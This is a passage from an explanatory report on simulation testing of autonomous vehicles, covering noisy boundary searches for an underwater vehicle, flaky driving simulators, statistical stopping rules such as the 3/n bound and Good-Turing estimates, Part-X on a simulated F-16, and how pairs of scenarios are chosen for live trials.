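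### Forty thousand scenarios, ten runs each

To find out which kind of noise the underwater simulation produced, the APL team added random currents, random variation in the vehicle's motion, and drift in its inertial navigation system, which estimates position from the vehicle's own movements. They ran each scenario ten times in the 40,000-scenario study mentioned earlier, which varied the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area. The vehicle had to visit two survey areas, which the team made small to make the task harder. It could detect obstacles with sonar but relied on its position estimate to find the survey areas and avoid the no-go areas.

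Three runs of scenario 70 ended in three different modes: total success, safety success only and mission success only. The vehicle followed roughly the same route each time, but small position errors made it miss a survey area in one run and cut through a no-go area in another. Its software did not allow for these errors when planning a path. The continuous measurements varied around an average roughly as in the sensor example, so the team concluded that their simulation mostly had fuzzy boundaries, which are easier for RAPT.

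These bands don't necessarily reveal a change in the vehicle's decisions, though. Mullins illustrates the problem with scenario 35775, in which the vehicle had an even chance of returning safely or hitting an obstacle on the way back. In some runs the software calculated that the vehicle had enough fuel to continue, and in others that it didn't. The scenario starts near the tidal peak that causes the early returns described above, so a slight difference in the position estimate could change the result.

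Scenario 35775 marks a real change of decision, yet its mission score varied less than the scores of scenarios where the vehicle always tried to reach the survey area. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the vehicle always heads for the area in one scenario, but navigation error makes it miss half the time. In another, it turns back about 400 metres away in half the runs and otherwise behaves as in the first:

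| | Always continues | Turns back in half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mission success | 50% | 25% |
| Variance of the yes-or-no score | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation of closest distance | 15 m | About 190 m |

A search based on mission success would rank the first scenario higher, where no decision changes, while a search based on distance would rank the second much higher. In Mullins's data, the variance of the distance to the survey area likewise spiked at scenario 35775.

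Mullins concludes that this boundary could not have been found with the yes-or-no success score, which is true of the mission score. But the safety score splits evenly at scenario 35775 because half the runs end in a collision, so a search that used both scores would probably have sampled the area anyway. The engineer would then have seen an unexplained collision on the way home, and still needed the distances to trace it to a decision about fuel.

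### Boundaries under navigation drift

Mullins and colleagues then increased the navigation drift and compared the boundaries for yes-or-no scores with those for continuous measurements. They plotted results for drifts of 0, 0.3 and 1 metre per second. At the highest rate, the position estimate would be off by 600 metres after ten minutes if the error kept growing in the same direction.

With no drift, the yes-or-no boundaries were clear lines. As drift increased, the vehicle began to miss its waypoint and then to enter no-go areas and hit obstacles more often. The lines widened and scattered until the algorithm classified the entire testing space as a boundary.

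The team also used sub-clustering to group the same kind of runs by their closest distance to the waypoint and to the recovery point. These boundaries stayed in place even when the vehicle consistently missed its target. The team then trained a classification tree to separate the scenarios on either side of each type of boundary. Its error rate for the yes-or-no boundaries rose with drift until it did no better than chance, but its error rate for the distance-based ones stayed constant.

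The difference makes sense if turning back early changes the closest distance by hundreds of metres while navigation error changes it by tens. Mullins and colleagues use it to distinguish unreliable navigation from unstable decisions. In scenario 70, the vehicle's navigation is unreliable but its decisions are stable, so a developer would improve the navigation or add a safety margin rather than rewrite the decision logic.

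However, stable boundaries don't make the vehicle more likely to succeed. At the highest drift rate, a map of distances would still show clearly where the vehicle turns back, even though it hardly ever completes its mission. A range operator deciding whether to launch also needs the failure probabilities. The team tested only two measurements, which they chose because both contribute heavily to mission and safety success. A boundary based on clearance from a no-go area would probably have blurred, since navigation error affects clearance directly. The team used the continuous measurements to sort finished runs, and Mullins suggests also using them to guide the search but doesn't test this.

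### Repeat a scenario or try a new one?

When two neighbouring scenarios end differently, they may lie on opposite sides of a sharp boundary, or both may lie in a wide band where either result is possible. Testers can distinguish these cases only by running each scenario repeatedly.

Measuring a failure rate precisely takes many runs. If a scenario fails in five runs out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate is roughly 19 to 81 per cent. With 50 failures in 100 runs, it narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 31 per cent.

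An engineer often needs only a rough answer. If one scenario in a pair fails in one of ten runs and the other in nine, the intervals for their failure rates are about 0 to 45 and 55 to 100 per cent, so the two clearly differ. If they fail in four and six runs, the intervals overlap heavily, and even 100 runs of each would barely separate rates of 40 and 60 per cent.

For a fixed number of runs, repeating scenarios leaves wider gaps between them, and how much wider depends on the number of parameters. The APL team's 400,000 runs covered 40,000 scenarios, which would be about 0.12 apart on a regular five-dimensional grid. If every run had used a new scenario, the spacing would have been 0.08. With eighteen parameters and a million runs, repeating each scenario ten times would increase the spacing only from 0.46 to 0.53. But it would also reduce the number of scenarios to 100,000. If a failure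 region filled one part in 100,000 of the space, 100,000 random scenarios would miss it 37 per cent of the time, while a million would almost certainly hit it.

New scenarios can also partly replace repeated runs of the same one. If ten scenarios are so close together that the failure probability barely changes between them, running each once gives about as good an estimate of that probability as running one scenario ten times, plus some information about its slope. This works with two or three parameters but not with eighteen, because even the nearest neighbours are then far apart.

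A sensible compromise is to run each scenario once during the search and repeat only the pairs that an engineer might use. For example, repeating both scenarios in each of the 765 pairs discussed earlier ten times would take 15,300 runs, less than 2 per cent of the original search.

### GenBo's rule for unreliable pairs

*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) builds a small amount of repetition into the search itself. The study tests neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. Its tool, GenBo, leaves the track unchanged and varies the car's starting position, speed and direction. A run succeeds if the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds.

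GenBo starts with two similar states from which the car succeeds. It makes both harder in small steps, for example by raising the speed, then uses a binary search to find a step at which one state succeeds and the other fails. In one pair for the best network, the states differed only in speed, which was about 24 km/h in one and 27 km/h in the other.

Biagiola and Tonella call a pair of nearby states, one that succeeds and one that fails, "inherently flaky" because the two can easily swap results. GenBo therefore reruns each new pair three times and keeps it if one state succeeds and the other fails in at least two of the three. After the search it repeats each pair ten more times and records how often the difference recurs. Any pair in which it recurs at least once counts as a likely boundary pair.

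How well the two-out-of-three rule works depends on the type of noise. If runs are independent and it doesn't matter which of the two states fails, the chances are:

| Failure probability of the two states | Results differ in one check | Pair passes two out of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 90% | 82% | 91% |

The rule removes most chance failures and keeps most real transitions. But it keeps half the pairs from the middle of a wide band, where the two states behave identically. Counting each state's failures separately would identify these pairs, because both states would fail about equally often.

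The final ten repetitions remove very few pairs, since a pair only has to recur once to be kept. This lenient rule suits GenBo's purpose of finding difficult situations for retraining. On other tracks, networks retrained on its pairs succeeded on average 1.7 to 3.7 times as often as the original networks. Someone choosing a pair for a live test would want a stricter rule.

### Mapping a chosen probability of failure

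RAPT's search tends to focus on the middle of a band, where success and failure are equally likely. A tester who can't risk losing the vehicle may care more about where the probability of failure reaches 1 or 10 per cent. Level-set methods can search for that line if the tester uses the failure probability as the score and chooses a threshold for it. The tester can use Letham and colleagues' look-ahead rules for yes-or-no results in this way.

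With a Gaussian process classifier, the tester converts the chosen probability into a value of the hidden function g and searches for the scenarios where g has that value. If a continuous measurement is available and its noise is roughly normal, the tester can instead search for a particular average clearance. With the 20-metre standard deviation used earlier, the targets would be:

| Chosen failure probability | Hidden function g | Mean clearance |
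|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 m |
| 10% | −2.2 | 26 m |
| 1% | −4.6 | 47 m |

The continuous measurement is much more efficient for rare failures. At a true failure rate of 1 per cent, ten yes-or-no runs will probably all succeed and reveal little, but measuring clearance in the same ten runs would give its average to within about 12 metres. Estimating the failure rate from those measurements assumes that the noise is normally distributed even far from the average, which a few runs can't confirm. The estimate would be badly wrong near a scenario like 35775, where the vehicle either continues or turns back and the distances form two separate clusters.

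### Simulators that vary by accident

Testers deliberately add drift and currents to a simulation, but a simulator can also give different results by accident. Software testers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing in it has changed. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, recommend controlling deliberate randomness with a seed, a number that makes the program repeat the same random sequence. A fixed seed makes a run reproducible and can make a fuzzy boundary sharp again, but a different seed may move the boundary. Accidental variation is harder to control because it can come from rounding, the order in which parallel tasks finish, or how busy the computer is.

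Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The results varied in 43.6 per cent of the scenarios; the team had reported just over 31 per cent in 2025. In one scenario, another car sometimes cut in ahead of the tested car and caused a severe crash, and sometimes cut in from behind and caused a milder one. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied. The two tests used different driving programs and scenarios, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference.

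The 43.6 per cent also includes scenarios that failed every time but with different numbers of violations, so the share that switched between pass and fail may be smaller. The study also found that the average similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10 per cent after 12 seconds. This sounds worse than it is, because the team multiplied the similarities of all the recorded observations and actions. Twelve seconds contain 480 of these, so even if each pair matched to 99.5 per cent, the product would be only 9 per cent.

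In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs diverged within the first three observations. This suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario, so the problem may be partly fixable.

The driving software's timing can also cause variation. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reran 658 simulated collisions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, nine times each. In any one rerun, 86 to 91 per cent of the collisions recurred, but only 71.6 per cent recurred in all nine. If every collision had been equally likely to recur, only about a third would have recurred in all nine. Most of the collisions were therefore highly repeatable, while only 50 to 68 per cent of the other 187 recurred in any one rerun.

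Apollo's planning module gave the same output whenever it received the same input. Results varied between runs because messages from other modules reached it at slightly different times. Huai and colleagues recorded these messages and replayed them to the planner alone, which reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 cases. Replaying messages is useful for fixing the planner, but it doesn't measure how often the complete system would produce those messages and crash.

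A simulation can give different results each time it runs, even without sensor noise. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 runs with identical settings and no sensor noise that still differed, because the software modules ran asynchronously and the program that calculated the car's movements was non-deterministic.

Flakiness can distort a search as well as its final results. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that rerunning tests changed both the scores that guided randomized searches and the number of failures they found. A search that keeps its worst results also tends to keep unlucky runs, so the failures it reports usually look more repeatable than they are. Before starting a large search, a tester could run a few dozen scenarios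 ten times each with all deliberate randomness switched off. Any remaining variation would come from the simulator or the timing of the software.

Debugging also takes more runs when results vary. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, shorten failing tests by removing parts that the failure doesn't need. They run the shortened tests repeatedly to check that they reproduce the same type of failure, because one test can fail in several ways. Their faster methods try several cuts before repeating runs to confirm them, and return to an earlier version if the failure has disappeared. In experiments on lift-control software, a small rover and a robot arm, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left less time for unrelated random effects to build up.

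Swapping parameters one at a time to find what triggers the change in a boundary pair also requires repeated runs. With ten runs per swap, checking all 765 pairs would take about 138,000 runs, or 16 per cent as many as the original search, so an engineer would probably begin with the pairs whose results differ most consistently.

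## When can a tester say that all failure regions have been found?

A tester can't show by simulation alone that all failure regions have been found, because a region can always be small enough to fit between the runs. The tester can only put a likely upper limit on how much of the testing space the missed regions fill. The simplest way to do that is with runs chosen without regard to earlier results, but an adaptive search makes as few of those runs as it can.

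### How a failure region stays hidden

RAPT's neighbour rule scores a candidate zero if its neighbours all had the same result, however far away they are. Suppose an obstacle can be anywhere in a square and the runs so far are 0.1 apart. The vehicle collides only if the obstacle is in a patch 0.05 wide that lies between four of those runs. A candidate in the middle of the patch scores zero because its five neighbours all succeeded.

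The search may still reach the patch by chance, because the program has to fill each batch. Suppose a batch holds 10,000 runs, and 5 per cent of the testing space is close enough to a known boundary to score above zero. With 20,000 candidates, about 1,000 score above zero, so the other 9,000 places go to candidates that score zero. With 400,000 candidates, about 20,000 score above zero and fill the whole batch. A larger pool of candidates therefore helps the search trace known boundaries, but can leave no runs for exploring the rest of the space.

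This weakness matters most when the software rarely fails. In the data for the Keyport trials, 57 per cent of runs broke a safety rule, so neighbouring runs often had different outcomes. If a vehicle instead fails in only one in 10,000 scenarios, almost every candidate scores zero until a run happens to fail. Later batches may then concentrate on the region around that failure.

RAPT's main search missed some boundaries, partly because the team had it follow only the top-level scores. Mullins reports that when the team ran extra simulations around the scenarios they had chosen for the trials, they found sub-boundaries that the original data had not revealed.

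### What evenly spread runs add

Spreading runs evenly limits the size of the gaps between them. With two parameters, a regular grid with a spacing of 0.01 takes about 10,000 runs, and any square failure region more than 0.01 wide must contain at least one of them if its sides line up with the grid. With eighteen parameters, 850,000 runs would be about 0.47 apart, so a box-shaped failure region could cover almost half the range of every parameter without containing a run.

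A Sobol sequence is better than a regular grid at finding failures that depend on only one or two parameters. A grid of 850,000 runs in eighteen dimensions has only two or three values of each parameter, while a Sobol sequence gives nearly every run a different value. If the vehicle failed whenever its starting charge fell within a certain 0.1 per cent of the range, about 850 of the Sobol runs would fail.

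Corso and colleagues describe ways to turn the size of the gaps into a stopping rule. One uses dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the testing space that contains no runs. Because this is hard to compute with many parameters, they also give an average version:

coverage = 1 − (average of min(dⱼ, δ)) / δ.

The tester lays a grid of reference points with spacing δ over the space and measures the distance dⱼ from each point j to the nearest run, counting any distance above δ as δ. Coverage is 1 minus the average distance divided by δ. For example, if δ is 0.1, half the points have a run 0.02 away and the other half have none within 0.1, then the average is 0.06 and the coverage is 40 per cent. The tester can stop when coverage is high enough or when further runs hardly increase it.

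This measure is valid however the tester chose the runs, including adaptively. But it only describes gaps, so to conclude that no failure region remains, the tester also has to assume that every failure region is larger than the gaps, which a black-box test gives little reason to believe.

### The 3/n bound

Independent random runs support a conclusion that doesn't depend on the shape or number of the failure regions. Let p be the share of the testing space filled by failures that the tester has not yet seen. Each random run misses them with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

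p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n runs reveal no new failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that unseen failures fill less than about 3/n of the space. For 30,000 runs, that is 1 part in 10,000. The confidence level means that if unseen failures filled more than this, so many runs would all miss them less than 5 per cent of the time.

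Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is much weaker here. After 30,000 runs without a failure, it shows only that the failing share is at most about 0.8 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 184 million runs. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gives almost exactly 3/n.

The bound also works for a system with known failures, if the tester defines the known regions before making the n runs and counts any failure outside them as new. Redrawing the regions afterwards to include a surprising failure would invalidate the bound. If the same scenario can succeed on one run and fail on another, the bound applies to the average probability of a new failure across the space, so it doesn't rule out a large region where failures are very rare.

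For the Keyport trials, the team assigned 30,000 of its 150,000 scenarios to a global search. If those were independent random draws, any type of failure that never appeared in them would probably fill less than 1 part in 10,000 of the space. But only 123,000 of all the scenarios produced usable results, because some were invalid and some runs failed on the computing cluster. If the global search lost the same share, the limit rises to about 1 in 8,200. The limit also leaves out any scenarios that consistently crash the simulator, which an engineer might want to examine.

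The formula doesn't strictly apply to a Sobol sequence, because each point depends on where the others are. It will often do at least as well as random draws, but the tester can't use the formula to calculate the confidence.

### Why adaptively chosen runs do not count

The bound assumes that every run has probability p of landing in the unseen failures. An adaptive search breaks this assumption by design. If it makes 120,000 runs along one known boundary, those runs provide almost no information about a failure region on the other side of the testing space. Counting them along with the 30,000 random runs would make the bound look five times as tight as the random runs justify.

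Statisticians can correct for uneven sampling if they know how likely the program was to choose each scenario. They weight each result by the scenario's probability in the model of real conditions, divided by the probability that the program would choose it, as Corso and colleagues explain. But this works only if the program could have chosen every scenario that leads to failure. RAPT takes the highest-ranked candidates, so it may have had no chance of choosing a scenario surrounded by successes.

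A tester can fix this by reserving part of every batch for random draws. If a fifth of all runs are random, each run has on average at least a p/5 chance of hitting an unseen failure, and the bound for n runs becomes 15/n. This is the same as using 3/n and counting only the random runs. The adaptive runs are still useful because they can trace the edges of a new region once a random run hits it.

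### How small a region can hide

A failure region that seems large to an engineer can fill a tiny share of the space. If a failure requires each of six parameters to lie within a particular tenth of its range, the region fills 0.1⁶, or one millionth, of the space. The chance that 850,000 random runs all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)^850,000, or about 43 per cent.

| Parameters that must each lie within a particular tenth of their range | Share of the space | Chance that 30,000 random runs miss it | Chance that 850,000 random runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit |
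|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost none | Almost none | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | Almost none | 30,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 0.02% | 300,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 97% | 43% | 3 million |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 99.97% | 99% | 300 million |

A failure region's share of the parameter space depends on how many conditions have to coincide and how narrow they are, not on the total number of parameters in the mission. Adding twelve parameters that have no effect on the failure leaves that share unchanged. If a failure occurs only when each of the eighteen parameters lies in a particular half of its range, its region fills about 4 millionths of the space, and 850,000 random runs would miss it about 4 per cent of the time.

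### Share of the space and probability in use

A failure region that fills one millionth of the testing space may still cause failures on most missions if routine use falls inside it, for example because operators always launch from the same place at the same time of day. The region's share of the space also depends on the ranges the tester chose. If a tester doubles the range of start times and finds no failures in the added hours, the share halves although the vehicle is no safer.

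To put an upper limit on the probability of failure in use, the tester has to draw scenarios in proportion to how often they will occur. If 30,000 such runs produce no failure, the 3/n rule implies that the vehicle probably fails on fewer than 1 mission in 10,000. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 missions could still be as high as 10 per cent. The result is useful, but it depends on a model of real conditions that may be wrong.

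The number of undiscovered failure regions is a separate matter. A hundred tiny regions may together be less likely to cause a failure than one larger one. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) proposes a limit on the number of requirements whose failure regions the tests have not yet hit, with each requirement weighted by severity. If the tests are independent and each has probability pⱼ of landing in region j, the expected total after k tests is

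Σ wⱼ (1 − pⱼ)ᵏ,

where wⱼ is the weight. Suppose two requirements have equal weights of 1, and their regions have probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. After 3,000 tests, the total is 0.05 + 0.97 = 1.02. The tester should therefore expect about one region to remain unhit, even though that region is very small.

A tester can use this method to set a stopping point in advance, but it needs candidate failure regions to count. It gets them from a mathematical model of the system in which some parameters are uncertain. Someone testing proprietary software as a black box wouldn't have such a model, so they would have no list of regions left to find.

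### Estimating unseen failures from those seen once

When runs fall into many types, the rare types provide information about those not yet seen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows this idea from ecology. An ecologist who has caught many species only once in a forest can expect the next catch to include a new one, but a new one is unlikely if every species has turned up dozens of times.

The Good-Turing estimate puts this into numbers:

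chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in n runs. To see why it works, imagine setting aside one of the n runs at random. Its type is missing from the other runs only if it occurred exactly once, and the chance of picking such a run is f₁/n. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to wartime work on the Enigma cipher.

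RAPT's sub-scores could serve as types. Suppose 30,000 random runs produce 40 different combinations of sub-scores, and six of these occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next random run shows a new combination is then 6/30,000, or 1 in 5,000. That chance could belong to a single missing combination or be spread across hundreds of much rarer ones. If no combination had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, while the 3/n bound would still allow for a chance of 1 in 10,000. The Good-Turing estimate is a best guess rather than an upper limit, so a cautious tester should look at the bound as well.

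The tester would have to define the types before clustering, because DBSCAN labels isolated runs as noise. Types seen only once would then be missing from its groups, and the estimate would wrongly be zero.

A tester can also use the method when no failures have been found. The types are then pieces of program code that a run reaches, or paths through the code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of discovering a new type is then an upper bound on the chance of exposing an error. The bound holds only if an undiscovered error would show up as a new type. In an autonomous vehicle it may not, since the same lines of code can steer the vehicle safely past one obstacle and into another.

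A single run can also reveal several types at once, which inflates the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a rarely used branch, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3 per cent.

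In tests on eight programs, the typical error of the corrected estimate was a fifth of the ordinary estimate's. A tester who waited for the ordinary estimate to fall below a threshold would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used the corrected estimate. The correction would also matter for RAPT, because one change in a vehicle's route can alter several of the 66 measurements.

### What adaptive search does to these estimates

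Good-Turing assumes that a tester draws runs the same way throughout. This assumption fails for most modern fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and alter them to create more. Böhme initially found that this did limited harm to the estimates. When he ran AFL, a popular fuzzer of this kind, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

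Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimates substantially understated the true risk. A tester who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed to search orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to fall that low. They attribute this to adaptive bias, which arises because the chance of discovering a particular error increases as the search uses earlier results to choose where to look. They propose estimates that try to correct for it.

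RAPT would probably have a similar problem. Suppose six types of failure have each occurred once. The search treats each one as a possible boundary and adds 100 runs around it. Most types now occur many times, so f₁ falls towards zero while n grows by 600. The estimate drops sharply, although none of the new runs were in the rest of the space.

Researchers have not settled how best to correct the bias. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, instead try to predict how quickly a continuing search will reach new code, which would help a tester decide whether to do more runs. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examine a proposal that the bias is smallest when the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Lee and Böhme also tried their estimate on adaptive fuzzing, where its error was up to ten times smaller than the ordinary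 estimate's, but their theory covers only runs drawn in a fixed way.

When scores are continuous, a tester may want to know how much worse they could get than the worst result so far. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the statistics of extremes to estimate the risk that a longer search would find a larger difference in behaviour between similar inputs. The same method could extrapolate from a vehicle's closest approaches to an obstacle. But it relies on the worst results seen so far, which may be a poor guide to a separate region where the software makes a different decision.

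One way to avoid adaptive bias is to let the system's users do the sampling. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) applies this idea to beta testing, in which people try software before its release. Their use shows how often different situations arise, so testers don't need a separate model of real conditions. Software with thousands of users can provide enough data, but a few dozen live runs of an underwater vehicle can't.

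### Stopping when the surrogate is confident

Methods that search for a pass-fail threshold usually stop when their surrogate model classifies every candidate scenario with enough confidence. Gotovos and colleagues end the search once every candidate's confidence band lies on one side of the threshold, to within a small tolerance. AK-MCS stops adding runs when every scenario in its population has a U of at least 2, which means that, under the model, each scenario has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of being misclassified.

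AK-MCS also checks whether its population is large enough. If the surrogate predicts that a share P of the N scenarios fail, the relative error of that share from random sampling is

√((1 − P) / (P × N)).

With P = 0.001 and N = 100,000, the error is about 10 per cent. The usual limit is 5 per cent, so the program would enlarge the population to about 400,000 and continue. This is a sensible check on the population's size, but P comes from the surrogate, so the formula doesn't account for any failure region missing from the surrogate.

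The surrogate can be wrong even where its predicted uncertainty is low. Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 50 metres from an obstacle and every run in an area has a clearance of about 200 metres. A Gaussian process fitted to such steady results will predict that clearance changes slowly, and it may give a standard deviation of only 10 metres between runs. U is then 15, so neither method would choose another run there. If the software steers the vehicle too close to the obstacle in a small region between those runs, the existing data won't show it. The guarantee of Gotovos and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the Gaussian process describes the score correctly.

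Some searches stop instead when the map hardly changes from one round to the next. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* lists this as a common stopping rule, along with running out of budget. A map can stop changing because it is complete or because the search has stopped looking elsewhere. A search that only refines boundaries, like one version that Moss and colleagues tested, can settle on one failure region and produce a stable map even if others exist.

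A tester can check any finished map by doing fresh random runs and counting how often the map wrongly predicts pass or fail. If 3,000 independent runs produce no wrong predictions, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the map is wrong about less than 0.1 per cent of the space. With one wrong prediction in n runs, the limit is about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 runs. This check doesn't rely on any assumptions about the surrogate, but it needs new runs if the tester has used the old ones to improve the map.

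### Part-X and its guarantee

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, set out to give a tester something useful to report when a search finds no failures. Their method divides the testing space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process in each one. The score is positive if the system meets its requirement and negative if it doesn't. The program works as follows:

1. It makes an initial set of runs in each unclassified box, then adds a few where the model expects the lowest scores.
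2. It estimates the lowest and highest plausible scores in the box.
3. If even the lowest is above zero, it classifies the box as safe. If even the highest is below zero, it classifies the box as failing.
4. It splits any other box in two and returns to step 1.
5. It keeps adding some runs to classified boxes, and reopens a box if the new results cast doubt on its classification.

The program stops when it has classified every box, when the remaining boxes are too small to split, or when the budget runs out. The tester gets a map of safe, failing and undecided boxes, and an estimate of the failing share of the space. The undecided boxes show where the program doesn't have enough evidence. Separate models handle jumps better than one model for the whole space.

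Pedrielli and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the space Part-X misclassifies. It builds on the following bound for the error within one box:

error ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1] / n.

Here n is the number of runs in the box, α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and P is a probability taken from the box's Gaussian process. Even with the most favourable value, P = 1, and α = 0.05, the limit is 28 per cent for a box with 40 runs and 1.8 per cent for one with 1,000. In the proof, the guaranteed probability is the product of one minus this limit over all the boxes. For ten boxes with 40 runs each, it is below 4 per cent, so the guarantee is weak for the numbers of runs used in the study.

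The assumptions are also demanding. The system must always give the same result for the same scenario, its score must vary smoothly within some set of subregions, and the settings of each Gaussian process must be known, although in practice the program estimates them. The smooth subregions can be any size, so a pocket of failure smaller than a box satisfies the smoothness assumption but can still be missed. The bound for a single box also comes from a theorem about random samples, but Part-X uses earlier results to choose some of its runs.

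### Tests on a simulated F-16

In practice, Part-X performed better than its formal guarantee would suggest. Pedrielli and colleagues tested it on a simplified model of an F-16's system for avoiding the ground. They varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw within narrow ranges, with the nose always pointing almost straight down. A run failed if the aircraft hit the ground within 15 seconds. They repeated the search 50 times at each starting altitude, with at most 5,000 runs per search:

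| Starting altitude | Part-X searches that found a crash | Random searches that found a crash | Failing share estimated by Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 per million |
| 2,338.0 ft | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.9 per million |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 4.2 per million |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | None | 3.3 per million |
| 2,338.5 ft | None | None | 3.1 per million |
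| 2,350 ft | None | None | 0.004 per million |
| 2,400 ft | None | None | 0 |

At 2,338.4 feet, 46 of the 50 Part-X searches found no crash although crashes were possible. A tester who ran only one search would most likely have seen nothing wrong. The estimate of 3.3 per million would have been a useful warning, but it is almost the same as the estimate at 2,338.5 feet, where no search found a crash.

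Part-X's advantage over random search may be larger than the table suggests, because each random search seems to have used about 150,000 runs, 30 times Part-X's budget. The paper mentions 250,000 random samples, but the published figures don't fit that as the total for all 50 random searches at one altitude. With that total, the six searches that found a crash at 2,338.2 feet would imply a failing share of at least 24 per million, and the paper reports less than 1 per million. About 150,000 runs per search fits much better.

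At 2,338.5 feet, the upper end of Part-X's 95 per cent interval is 8.8 per million. This interval uses all 50 searches, which could total 250,000 runs. If the same number of independent random runs produced no crash, the 3/n bound would give a limit of 12 per million without a surrogate model. Part-X was clearly better at finding rare crashes, but its upper limit on the remaining risk was only slightly lower than the 3/n bound.

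All of these tests had two or three inputs, and Pedrielli and colleagues leave larger problems for later work. Splitting each of eighteen parameters in two once would create 262,144 boxes, and 30 initial runs in each, as in the F-16 study, would total about 7.9 million runs. Part-X can also analyse runs from another search without adding more, so a tester could use it to find which parts of an existing map have too little data. That search would need a suitable continuous score, and with many parameters most of the space would probably remain undecided.

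Pedrielli and colleagues also describe an earlier method that uses conformal regression, a way of attaching error limits to predictions. The method estimates the highest and lowest scores in each part of the space, with a stated probability of being right. The tester has to fix the sampling distribution beforehand, which loses much of the benefit of adaptive sampling but makes the probability easier to justify.

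### What formal verification can add

Formal verification can rule out failures in every scenario, including failures confined to very small regions. It uses a mathematical model of the system, rather than test runs, to prove that a safety property always holds or to find a case where it doesn't. Corso and colleagues point out that even with such a model, large problems are difficult because verification must consider every possible execution. They wrote in 2021 that researchers could verify properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large.

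Verifying one part of a vehicle's software can still reduce what testers have to cover in simulation. For the underwater vehicle, engineers might prove that the software always commands a return when its estimate of the remaining distance exceeds what the battery can cover. Testers would then not have to search for scenarios in which the software breaks that rule, but they would still have to search for ones in which the estimate is wrong, for example because the current is stronger than the software allows for. A proof about the whole vehicle would need a model of the currents, the sonar and the vehicle's motion, and would hold only as far as that model is accurate.

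## How are live tests chosen from a simulated map?

A simulated map shows where a vehicle's behaviour probably changes, but testers need live runs to find out whether the real vehicle's behaviour changes there too. They can usually do very few. For the Keyport trial in November 2017, the APL team had time for 24 runs in the water. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that testers of robot arms often manage only 10 to 60 trials. The choice of runs depends on what the tester wants to learn. The Keyport team mainly wanted to know whether the simulated boundaries exist in the water, so they picked pairs of similar scenarios that should end differently.

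### Ten scenarios out of 123,000

The 123,000 usable runs of the 13-parameter mission included many pairs of runs on the boundary between safety success and safety failure. Most were poor candidates for a live test because the only difference was that the vehicle clipped a no-go area in one run. A small steering or position error in the water could reverse that result, and the test would reveal little about the vehicle's decisions.

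The team therefore looked further down the score tree. They estimated which sub-scores had the most influence on the overall results, then chose five pairs, each on a different sub-boundary:

| Pair | What differs between the two runs | Why the team chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the vehicle enters no-go area 1 on its way to the first waypoint | If the area is too close, the vehicle neither steers round it nor gives up the waypoint |
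| 2 | Whether the vehicle gives up waypoint 2 or tries to reach it and enters no-go area 3 | The vehicle's route changes sharply with the distance between the area and the waypoint |
| 3 | Whether the vehicle completes all the mission areas or leaves early | It tests how fuel and the transmission window affect how much work the vehicle does |
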